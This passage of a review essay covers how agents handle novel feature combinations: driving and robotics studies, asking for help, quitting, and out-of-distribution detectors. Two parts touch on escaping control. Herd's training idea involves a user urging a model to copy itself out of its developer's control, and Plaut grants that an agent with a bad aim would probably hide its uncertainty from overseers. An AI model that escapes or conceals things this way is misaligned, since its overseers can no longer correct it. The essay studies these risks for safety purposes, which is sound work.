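| The right action depends on | Fewest cases that determine it |
|---|---|
| Each feature separately, with effects that add | 46 |
| Features and pairs of features | 856 |
| All five features jointly | 100,000 |

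The 46 cases are one baseline and 45 variants, each with one feature changed to one of its nine other values. The next row adds 81 cases for each of the ten pairs of features, with both features changed at once. If someone picks the cases at random instead, about 1,460 are enough for additive effects, with a probability above 90 per cent, according to a further theorem by Mahajan and colleagues. This figure is rough because the theorem holds only when features have sufficiently many values.

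All these counts assume that an agent learns each case perfectly and uses the right rule to fill in the rest. Even so, they show that the more a designer knows about which features interact, the fewer combinations the training data must contain.

### Changing several driving conditions at once

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested whether such effects add up in driving. The policies steered through scenes in VISTA, a simulator that builds them from recordings of real roads. Five features varied: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather, the time of day and the other road users (cars or animals). Most policies trained only on rural roads on dry summer days with cars, and the tests changed one, two or three of these features. A run succeeded if the policy drove for 200 steps, just under seven seconds, without a crash or anything else that ended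 the run early.

The two simpler policies in the table learned their image features from the driving data alone. The others used image features from DINO and BLIP-2, large networks already trained on other images. "Transformer" here means a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
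| Transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

Both simpler policies succeeded every time in familiar conditions, and the first change caused most of their decline. The pretrained features helped far more than the choice of network did, but using them is slower. BLIP-2 takes about 2.4 seconds per image, compared with 17 milliseconds for the plain transformer.

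Averaged over policies, moving from the country to the city cut success by about 31 per cent, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals cut it by 10 per cent and rain by 7. A city at night cut success by 29 per cent, less than the 62 per cent expected if the separate effects added up. A rainy city with animals cut it by 22 per cent, compared with an expected 48.

Other combinations were much worse. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together cut success by 81 per cent, which Mallak and Maalouf present as a case of compounding effects. But this figure can only come from a policy trained in spring, and their spring policy was a transformer trained on just five recordings, without pretrained features. The averages for the city and for night include much stronger policies, so part of the 81 per cent may come from the policy rather than the combination.

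Results for a single policy give a fairer comparison. These are the success rates of the BLIP-2 policy trained only on rural roads by day:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| **Rural** | 100% (training) | 92.1% |
| **Urban** | 60.6% | 84.8% |

If the two effects simply added, the figure for the city at night would be 60.6 + 92.1 − 100 = 52.7 per cent, which is 32 points below the actual figure. Darkness made country roads slightly harder and city streets much easier. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make important edges visible again. The day and night recordings may also come from different streets, so the result shows an interaction but not its cause.

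In these tests the changed features mostly took values absent from the policy's training, such as night after training only by day. A test of a new combination of familiar values would train a policy in the countryside by day and night and in the city by day, then have it drive in the city at night. Mallak and Maalouf trained a policy on those three conditions, but their main results don't include its success rate in the city at night with cars. In the city at night with animals, it succeeded 86.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 86.0 per cent for the policy trained on one condition.

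Broader training did help elsewhere. Adding rural nights to the training data raised success in the city by day from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent, while success in the original conditions fell only from 100 to 98.3 per cent. The choice of conditions mattered as well as the amount of data. Training on one autumn recording gave an average success rate of 51.5 per cent, compared with 45.4 per cent for five spring recordings. The reported gain of 11.8 percentage points from using 14 recordings instead of five is misleading, because the five came from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points.

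### Islands, lakes and bays

Seth Herd, who spent about two decades in a lab modelling brain function with neural networks, makes a more general case for broad training coverage in *Broadening the training set for alignment*. He finds the usual division into in-distribution and out-of-distribution too coarse, because it matters how far a case lies outside the training data and in which direction. He compares the training data to an island and uses examples from a network that recognises forks.

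If a network trained on forks with three and five tines is shown one with four, the new fork falls in a gap with training data almost all around it. If the network trained on forks with three to five tines and is shown one with six, the new fork has training data on most sides, but none with six or more tines. A two-tined wooden fork, lit from above and seen from below through a glass table, is far from any of the training data.

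Developers train language models mostly as chatbots and for limited tasks. Herd thinks it risky to hope that good behaviour there will carry over to decisions with far higher stakes, so he proposes adding scenarios about such decisions to the training data. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. Developers would vary both the kind of decision and details that should make no difference, such as the scenario's wording and length. He expects that a small proportion of such examples could help at little cost.

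He thinks broader training would not solve the problem alone, and he is unsure how much it would help. It could even backfire if the added examples teach a model that it has goals that the rest of its training contradicts. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and resolve it in a way its developers would not like.

The toy-car experiment is a small example of broad training working. The teacher network trained at several speeds drove well enough at both test speeds to supply the data, but the experimenters knew which feature to vary. Herd's lake and bay are also gaps along a single feature, the number of tines, and there are far more gaps in how features combine.

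Rare combinations are the main weakness of coverage. Suppose 100,000 unusual combinations each occur once in every ten million driving situations, so together they make up 1 per cent of driving. A data set of one million situations has slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of including any particular one. About 0.9 per cent of later driving would then involve an unusual combination missing from the data. With ten times as much data, the figure would still be about 0.37 per cent.

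Designers can deliberately add rare cases, such as the 121 constructed cases, but only for features they have thought of. A designer who listed only speed, road type and weather would not think to add a case with a traffic light on the back of a truck. The designer would first have to list what the traffic light is attached to as a feature.

### Robots that had both structure and coverage

If neither approach is enough alone, using both might help. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2024) provide a good test of this in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. Each of their simulated tasks combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective, with four options for each, which makes 256 tasks. They compared ordinary networks with modular ones, which have a separate module for each arm, object, obstacle and objective. For each task, the modular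 network connects the four matching modules.

After training on expert recordings of 224 tasks, an ordinary network that imitated the expert succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the 32 remaining tasks, and a modular one succeeded 88 per cent of the time. The modular structure clearly helped when the training data covered most of the tasks. In a harder test, the training data included only one task that used the IIWA arm and 55 that used the other arms. On the 63 remaining tasks with the IIWA arm, the ordinary imitator succeeded 2 per cent of the time and the modular one 11 per cent. The best modular agent reached 18 per cent.

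If the effects of the arm, object, obstacle and objective simply added up, an agent could learn the effect of the IIWA arm from that one task and the rest from the other 55. The modular networks had success rates of at least 95 per cent on their training tasks, but training a module in only one task gives no reason to expect it to work in others. The harder test also had only a quarter as many training tasks, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

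The quality of the recordings mattered too. The best success rate on new tasks was also 18 per cent when 76 of the 224 tasks had expert recordings and the other 148 had recordings from barely trained agents.

Larger models do not automatically recombine what they know either. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports a test of SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. In training, each object appeared in three of five regions, and the test put it in one of the other two. Success fell from 44 per cent to zero, because the arm no longer reliably moved towards the object named in the instruction. Any two objects had shared at least one region in training, so the lines in the drawing described earlier would connect every object with every region. The data were therefore enough for an additive rule to fill in the missing pairs, but the model did not learn such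 a rule from ordinary training.

Planning ahead is one possible remedy. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a system that uses a learned world model to simulate actions before the robot carries them out. On tasks that join several practised steps, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the same system without simulation. These tasks involve new sequences rather than new combinations of features at one moment. Tests with new layouts are closer to the present question, and success in those rose from 37.7 to 82 per cent.

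Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, found that when familiar objects, destinations and backgrounds occur in new combinations, such models often fail to locate the right target but can still handle the object once the arm is near it. Their method, ReGuide, directs the model to the correct target. Its largest gains in success rate on new combinations were 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot, with no loss on standard tasks. If the diagnosis is right, demonstrations need not cover every pairing of object and place, as long as the robot has a separate and more reliable way to find the object.

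## The view that an agent should notice and act cautiously

Better network structure and broader training leave fewer combinations that an agent cannot handle, but some always remain. Even the modular robots that had practised most of their tasks failed about one time in eight on the ones they had not practised. On this view, an agent should therefore also notice when a situation is unfamiliar and act cautiously, for example by slowing down, stopping or asking a person.

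### Plaut's argument

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley sets out a research agenda built on this idea. Plaut argues for it by ruling out the alternatives. Nobody can train an agent on every possible situation, partly because the agent will meet things that did not exist during its training.

An agent also cannot always generalise correctly, because its training data may not settle what is correct. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on worktops that held only mugs and ingredients, and one day a vase is in the way. Its training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. There are too few people to watch every system constantly for mistakes, and a person may react too slowly to check each action before it happens. A second AI system could supervise instead, but it might also generalise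 wrongly.

The vase argument is strongest for agents that learn only from their own task. Language models are trained on a lot of text about vases, so a robot built on one could guess that the owner would like to keep this one. But that would still be a guess, and asking the owner would settle it.

Plaut therefore wants agents to request supervision when they are uncertain or out of distribution, and to do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. One person could then supervise many agents. One objection is that an agent with a bad aim would hide its uncertainty. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but he intends asking for help to be part of training, not a way to catch misbehaviour afterwards. If designers make an agent uncertain about its own objective, it has a reason to ask. Making such an agent is the hard part, as the first of his projects shows.

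### A mentor for the CoinRun agent

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) returned to the agent that runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. They gave it a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. At every step, the first agent either chose the action itself or let the mentor choose. Some rules for when to ask the mentor used the first agent's action probabilities. Under one such rule, the agent asked the mentor when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Other rules used an anomaly detector.

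Over 1,000 levels, the agent got the coin more often with every rule than it did alone. But with the rules based on action probabilities, it mostly called the mentor at the far wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than these rules and about as well as the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many come early in the level, before the agent has made a mistake.

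They then trained two more networks, directly on the test levels, to decide when to ask. The one that received the game image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal activity, asked less often with a coin present (6.1 per cent) than without one (13.4 per cent), and tended to ask near ledges. The first agent's network apparently does not represent the coin at all. If so, no rule based on its internal activity could detect that the coin had moved.

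Plaut also describes a follow-up in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. Under one of the two best rules, the agent asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. With a probability of 0.5 per cent, an agent has a 39 per cent chance of having asked after 100 steps and a 92 per cent chance after 500, so the mentor is more likely to step in when the agent is making no progress. Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, most of these requests would come too late.

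### Quitting

A language model often has no mentor to ask, but it can stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), twelve language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools, and another model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. According to Plaut, a sentence telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. A longer instruction, to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely, raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. (Plaut writes that the longer instruction also cost less helpfulness, but these averages show the reverse.)

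The study did not test an instruction that asked for care without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come from the reminder about safety, as Plaut acknowledges. The gain still suggests that these models could recognise many risky situations and had been carrying on regardless.

### What can be guaranteed

Plaut also looked for mathematical guarantees. Trial and error offers none when mistakes are permanent. For example, an agent might have to choose once between two actions, one that earns a reward of 1 at every later step and one that earns 0 forever. The agent can't tell them apart beforehand, and after the choice it is too late to learn. With a mentor, the agent can find out which action is right without trying the wrong one.

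*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develop this idea. They assume "local generalisation", which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. In its simplest form,

loss ≤ L × distance

where the distance measures how different the two situations are, and L is the most that each unit of distance can cost. The agent asks when its situation is too far from those it knows, and otherwise follows a standard learning algorithm. Under further technical assumptions, both the number of requests and the total shortfall compared with the mentor then grow more slowly than the number of steps. If requests grew with the square root of the steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. Its rate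 of asking would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The algorithm has to compute these distances perfectly, which Plaut concedes is unrealistic. New combinations make the problem worse. A truck carrying traffic lights looks much like a truck carrying anything else, so an algorithm that measured distance by appearance would apply advice about one to the other.

Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). Their agent can follow its trained policy or abstain, which always earns 0. They assume that the policy's reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose driving earns 1 at familiar speeds, and the reward falls by at most 0.05 for each km/h above them. At 10 km/h above, the policy earns at least 0.5, so trying it is safe. At 60 km/h above, it might earn −2. The algorithm tries the policy in situations close to familiar ones, stops using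 it where the results are bad, and abstains in situations that are too unfamiliar.

Driving fits these assumptions badly. The theorem requires each situation to be independent of the last, but a car doing 150 km/h will be doing about 150 a moment later. Tyres also lose their grip abruptly. The agent needs an action that is safe everywhere, and a moving car may not have one.

### Several networks judge each plan

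Some years before Plaut's agenda, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) described a driving system that combines cautious planning with asking for help. The method, robust imitative planning, first trains several networks on recordings of an expert driver, each with different random starting weights and its own random sample of the recordings. Given a scene x and a plan y, a sequence of future positions, network k returns log q_k(y|x), a score that is high if the expert would probably have driven that way.

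Because the networks can disagree widely in unfamiliar scenes, the system judges a plan by its worst score and picks the plan whose worst score is highest:

best plan = argmax over y of min over k of log q_k(y|x)

The full version adds a term for how close the plan gets to the destination. Here is an example with three networks, two plans and invented scores, for a car that has never met a roundabout:

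| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight across the island | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Slow down and go round | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

Networks 1 and 2 have learned that experts drive straight on where the road continues ahead, and either of them alone would send the car across the island. Averaging the three networks' scores would do the same. Judging each plan by its worst score from any network favours going round the island, because none of the three rates that plan as very unlikely.

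An adaptive version of the method then checks the variance of the chosen plan's scores and, if it exceeds a threshold, calls the expert. With a threshold of 5, the car would go round without calling. If network 2 had given "go round" −11 instead of −5, the worst score for going round would be −11, compared with −9 for crossing the island. The system would choose to cross, but because the variance of that plan's scores is 14.2, it would call the expert first. It would then add the expert's driving to the training data and update the networks.

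The variance measures only disagreement. If all three networks gave every plan a score of −20, meaning the expert would hardly ever drive that way, the variance would be zero and the car would not ask.

Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one simulated town and tested them in busy traffic and on kinds of road the town lacked, such as hills and roundabouts. The table shows the percentage of trips completed without an infraction.

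| How the system scores a plan | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Best score of several | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Worst score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

Using several networks clearly helped, unless the system trusted the most optimistic one. The evidence for using the worst score rather than the average is weaker, since the average did better on hills and slightly better in the busy town. These differences are small, given that the tests ran ten trials in each of four to eleven scenes. The claim to beat every earlier method also has an exception in the busy town, where a system that received the simulator's true state succeeded 65.5 per cent of the time.

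Even the best version failed at more than half of the roundabouts. In some scenes, the networks disagreed strongly, so the system had detected the problem, but none of its plans was good enough. Success on the hardest tasks rose when the car could ask for help and learn from the answers. But the help came from the simulator's own autopilot, so the test did not include the delay of a human reply.

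### A planner that signals it is stuck

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask and must get past an obstacle on its own. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, using simulated robots that already had a planner. In their simplest example, a robot has to move along a row of cells and switch on a light at the end. The planner knows how to move and how to use the switch, but its model of the world has no doors. When a door blocks the way, the robot tries to move and stays where it is.

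The planner predicts the effect of every action. If a prediction fails, so that the next step of the plan cannot begin, the planner outputs a "stuck" signal. The robot then switches to a second policy, the "bridge policy", which learns by trial and error. One of its actions is to hand control back to the planner, so it only has to learn how to open the door, not how to complete the whole task.

The bridge policy receives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches its goal, multiplied by 0.8 for each action taken before the last one. Handing over to the planner counts as one action, however many steps the planner takes. Opening the door with two actions and then handing over earns a reward of 0.8² = 0.64, while taking six actions first earns 0.8⁶ = 0.26. In two of the three test environments, the robots learned to get past doors after about 150 practice runs. They could then handle several doors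 in a row, because the bridge policy used information about only the nearest object.

This method suits failures that do little harm and are easy to notice. The signal comes only after an action has failed, and Li and colleagues leave unsafe actions out of their study. A car would have to leave the road before it could learn about fast bends this way. If a car brakes for a stop sign on a billboard, it gets no signal at all, because the brakes work exactly as predicted.

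### When familiar rules conflict for the first time

An agent may also know every rule that applies and still be unable to follow them all at once. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, set out what an agent would need in such cases. They propose a five-step process:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on the existing policy.
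2. Work out what kind of conflict it is, such as two duties that compete for the same time or fuel.
3. Look for further information that might bear on it.
4. Propose several courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry out the choice and check whether it resolves the conflict.

In one of their examples, an uncrewed naval ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere behind it. It has enough fuel to go back 10 nautical miles, but the sailor may be 15 miles back. A policy that weighs the value of a rescue against the value of returning does well on average over 1,000 simulated cases, but it sometimes sends the ship back to port after the ship has spotted the sailor, which most people would find unacceptable. A better policy gives up the search when fuel runs low but always completes the rescue once the ship has found the sailor,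 and it achieves nearly the same results.

In another example, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can protect only one. Ranking the rules does not help, because the same duty applies to all four ships. The most successful strategy was to multiply each ship's likely ransom by the chance of arriving in time. To use invented numbers, a ship with a likely ransom of 2 million and a 70 per cent chance (1.4 million) would take priority over one with a likely ransom of 5 million and a 20 per cent chance (1 million). The third step matters when a recent memo reports that some merchant ships now carry water cannons, because an agent that ignores the memo may protect a ship that could have defended itself.

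Sometimes the agent can avoid the conflict. If the ship has to fight pirates and inspect a drifting object, it can send a drone to mark the object with a beacon and inspect it later. The agent then combines two familiar abilities in a new way instead of falling back on a preset response.

Jones and colleagues describe what an agent would need to know, but have not built one that does all this. They assume the relevant information is available, and they judged for themselves which decisions people would approve of. They acknowledge that careful evaluation can conflict with the need to respond quickly. An agent steering a ship may have several minutes to decide, while one driving a fast car has seconds.

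### Caution at 200 km/h

Suppose a car trained only at speeds up to 130 km/h is travelling at 200 km/h on a motorway and detects that this is unfamiliar. Unlike Plaut's robot, it cannot do nothing. Simple physics and assumed reaction times give a rough estimate of the consequences of its other options.

Braking hard endangers whoever is behind. If another car follows one second behind at the same speed, the gap is 56 metres. Both cars can brake at 7 m/s², but the second driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. By then, the gap has shrunk by 8 metres and is closing at 10.5 m/s. The second car hits the first about 6 seconds after the first began braking, at a relative speed of 38 km/h. A car that managed to stop in a motorway lane would also be an obstacle for everyone behind it.

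Asking a person takes time too. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the problem and take over, a car at 200 km/h travels 278 metres before they do. Even an immediate response to a warning may come too late. Filos and colleagues measured their networks' disagreement four seconds before each crash and found it useful as a warning. At 200 km/h, the car covers 222 metres in four seconds but needs 276 metres to stop under the assumptions used earlier, so it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 99 km/h. At 120 km/h, the same warning would let it stop with 20 metres to spare.

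Remote helpers would also have to deal with false alarms. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if one decision in 10,000 triggers a needless request, the car sends 3.6 of them an hour. If each request takes two minutes, one helper can serve at most eight cars, and only if their requests never overlap. A sudden snowstorm might make all the cars send requests at once. Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor. He argues that nobody should deploy high-stakes agents without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to do so anyway.

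The fallback may itself fail at an unfamiliar speed. Suppose the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, shared between turning and braking, and the preset response is to brake at 7 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 500 metres, turning takes v²/r, and the total demand is √((v²/r)² + 7²):

| Speed | Needed for turning | Total with preset braking | Within the limit of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 2.6 | 7.5 | Yes |
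| 200 km/h | 6.2 | 9.3 | No |

The response that is safe at 130 makes the car skid at 200. Filos and colleagues found a related problem when they gave their system a library of 64 typical manoeuvres, taken from the expert's driving in familiar scenes. Choosing from the library was about 20 times faster and worked just as well in familiar scenes, but they judged it "not useful" in unfamiliar ones.

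One reply is that the car can slow down gradually. If it brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 7, the driver behind has time to respond, and the gap shrinks by only about 3 metres. The car also doesn't need to stop, because after about 10 seconds and 446 metres it is back at 130 km/h, a speed it has practised. In the bend, turning and gentle braking together need only 6.5 m/s², within the limit. But gradual slowing helps only if the road ahead is clear. If the unfamiliar thing is an obstacle 200 metres away, the car has to brake hard despite the driver behind, so it still has to judge what kind of unfamiliar situation it is in.

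Engineers can also test the fallback in advance, which is much easier than testing the whole policy. Braking safely depends on a few physical quantities, such as speed, the sharpness of the bend, the grip of the road and the distance to other vehicles, and does not require recognising billboards or reading signs. Ten values of each quantity make 10,000 combinations, which a simulator can cover. These tests would reveal the skid in the table, and engineers could then reduce the braking force in fast bends. Testing cannot make a fallback safe where every option is bad, for example when the car is already going too fast for the bend.

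The simplest protection is to limit where and how the system may operate. A car that cannot exceed 130 km/h under automatic control avoids the problem at 200, and a cap tied to the local speed limit would also prevent it from driving at 100 in a 50 zone. Such limits make the system less useful. As with broader training, designers can set limits only on features they have thought of. Conditions can also change during a journey, so a car allowed to drive itself only in clear weather still needs a fallback that works in fog.

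## Whether an agent can tell that a combination is new

An agent can slow down or ask for help in an unfamiliar situation only if it can detect one. The usual tool is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags it when the score passes a threshold. These detectors often work well on broken sensors and strange objects, but new combinations are harder to detect because each feature looks normal on its own.

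### What four kinds of detector measure

Some detectors estimate how common an input was in training. To detect a car doing 100 in a 50 zone, they have to estimate the probability of the speed and the limit together, because each is ordinary by itself. But these estimates need far more data as features are added. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) lists this as the main weakness of kernel density estimation, a standard method.

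A related method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. A large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar input. If the network has to compress speed and speed limit into one number, it can learn to rebuild the usual pairs but not a speed of 100 in a 50 zone. If it can use two numbers, it can copy each feature separately and may rebuild the new pair as well as the old ones.

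Other detectors measure either distance in a network's internal activations or disagreement between several networks. Measuring distance worked for the toy-car networks that received three images. Both methods can miss a car travelling at 100 in a 50 zone if the networks learned to steer by the road alone.

A detector can also predict what will happen next and compare the prediction with what happens. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), for example, a force pushes a simulated spacecraft up and to the right as it is landing, and the predicted images begin to differ from the real ones. This method can find changes that no single observation shows, such as a heavier load.

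Prediction errors reveal a new combination only if its consequences are surprising. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard moves past a self-driving car as any billboard would, so the error can stay low even while the car brakes for the sign. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) assumes that the policy is also uncertain wherever the prediction error is high, because the policy and the world model learned from the same data. Even if that is true, a low error doesn't mean that the policy is right.

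### Eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. Each fault began a third of the way through the flight, which left 334 steps to detect it. The table gives averages over all nine faults for six of the detectors. A detector that never raised an alarm counts as taking 334 steps.

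| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of short stretches of flight | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement between networks | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |

The detector with the highest AUROC was the slowest of these six to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal flights, so faulty steps often scored above normal ones but below the threshold. AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether an alarm will come in time.

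One of the faults resembles a new combination. It takes some of the eight numbers that describe the spacecraft and shuffles each one's values over time. Each number keeps the same set of values, so checking its overall distribution would not reveal the fault, but its values no longer match those of the other numbers. The best detector, which uses statistics of short stretches of flight, reached an AUROC of 0.999 and raised the alarm immediately. But shuffling also creates easily detected jumps from one step to the next. A car doing a steady 100 in a 50 zone produces no such jumps, so the test probably makes new combinations look easier to detect than they are.

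The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or beat more elaborate detectors on standard tests with about 600 times less computing. The average alone cannot reveal a new combination if each feature's average is normal, so only the similarity measure could detect it.

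### When the input stays the same

No detector that receives only the input can detect a pure task shift, because the distribution of inputs stays the same. Any score computed from the inputs therefore has the same distribution before and after the shift. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of inputs before the shift will also flag 5 per cent afterwards, and the AUROC is 0.5.

Delay creates a similar problem. In another spacecraft fault, each observation arrives up to ten steps late. The old observations are ordinary, so density-based detectors cannot detect the change. Even the best detector, which used prediction errors, reached an AUROC of only 0.697.

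To find a task shift, a detector needs information about the results of actions. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tested such a detector on emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent received its speed and the distance to the obstacle ahead, then braked or accelerated. A separate network estimated the distance from camera images. All training took place in clear midday weather.

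The detector predicts the next speed and distance from recent ones and from the agent's actions. In familiar conditions, its errors scatter around zero. In changed conditions, they should tend to one side, and a t-test checks whether that tendency is too strong to be chance:

τ = D̄ / (σ̂/√T)

Here D̄ is the average error over T steps and σ̂ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the average error is 0.3 standard deviations, τ is 1.5 after 25 steps, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.15), and 2.1 after 50 steps (p = 0.04). The size of normal errors varies with the situation, so Gardille and Ahmad trained another network to estimate σ̂ from the current state and action.

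The detector was tested on two changes, each of which sometimes made the agent hit the obstacle. Its AUROC was 0.82 when the car accelerated 10 per cent harder than in training, and 0.93 when heavy rain at sunset made the camera network overestimate distances.

The rain test shows how a mismatch between two plausible numbers can emerge over time. At 10 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle shrinks by 1 metre per step. If the camera network overestimates every distance by 20 per cent, its estimate shrinks by 1.2 metres per step, which doesn't match the speed. But if it overestimated every distance by 5 metres, its estimate would still shrink by 1 metre per step, and the detector wouldn't detect the error.

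The detector is too slow for an emergency that has already begun. Gardille and Ahmad consider the test significant only after more than 50 steps, or 5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers 69 metres in that time, but it can stop in 28 metres under the assumptions used earlier. The method is better suited to lasting changes, such as a modified engine, that it can find before the next emergency. The t-test also assumes that errors are independent, but errors 0.1 seconds apart hardly are, so its p-values are probably too small.

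### Whether a detector makes a robot safer

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, asked whether detectors would prevent accidents. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 test episodes. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

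The researchers compared three detectors, all fitted to 100 normal episodes. One measured the distance from the current state to recorded states. Another predicted several steps ahead from the recent sequence of states. The third, PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action.

They first counted every step in a changed environment as unknown, whether or not anything went wrong. By this standard, the detectors were nearly equal, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. They then tested whether the alarm came early enough to prevent an accident. For each dangerous episode, they replayed the run and froze the arm at earlier and earlier steps until this prevented the fall. The table shows the results for PEDM.

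| Change | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by freezing | AUROC | Timely alarm in dangerous episodes | Alarm in harmless episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
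| Box already moving | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

Across the five changes, the three detectors gave a timely alarm in an average of 52, 55 and 65 per cent of dangerous episodes, and an alarm in 85, 84 and 81 per cent of harmless ones. With the moving box, PEDM raised an alarm in all 32 harmless episodes. Whether those alarms were false depends on whether "unknown" means that an accident is coming or only that the environment has changed.

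The figures for timely alarms seem to be percentages of all dangerous episodes, including those that freezing the arm could not have prevented. If so, no detector could have scored above 40 per cent with the moving box, and PEDM's alarms came in time in about 122 of the 151 preventable episodes overall. On these figures, PEDM would have made the robot considerably safer but would also have frozen the arm in about three quarters of the harmless episodes. Haider and colleagues calculated this from replays and did not let a detector control the arm.

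Each detector was best at finding the kind of novelty it measured. The detector that measured distance to recorded states gave a timely alarm in 92 per cent of dangerous episodes with the box near the table's edge, but in only 10 per cent with the heavy box. The robot's observations don't include weight, so the heavier box looks normal until the arm tries to move it.

Haider and colleagues list other ways to define "unknown", including differences in meaning, expected reward or task. For example, a robot that has learned to pick up boxes and now has to throw them will pass through new states, although its surroundings are the same. The strictest definition counts everything that did not literally occur in training as unknown. It allows firm guarantees about the agent's behaviour, but leaves no room for generalisation.

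### False alarms when new combinations are rare

Haider and colleagues set their thresholds so that about 1 per cent of ordinary steps would raise an alarm. Over 50 steps, that gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the steps are independent. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the real cases.

This trade-off is worse for rare events. Suppose one driving situation in 10,000 is a new combination that the agent can't handle. Suppose also that the detector's scores follow a bell curve in ordinary situations, and the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations in dangerous ones. The AUROC is then 0.98, better than most results in this field. One million situations include 100 dangerous ones, and three possible thresholds give these results:

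| Threshold (standard deviations above the ordinary average) | Dangerous situations found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 95 | 5 | about 88,000 | 1 in 920 |
| 2.33 | 75 | 25 | about 10,000 | 1 in 130 |
| 3.72 | 24 | 76 | about 100 | 1 in 5 |

The general formula is

P(dangerous | alarm) = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

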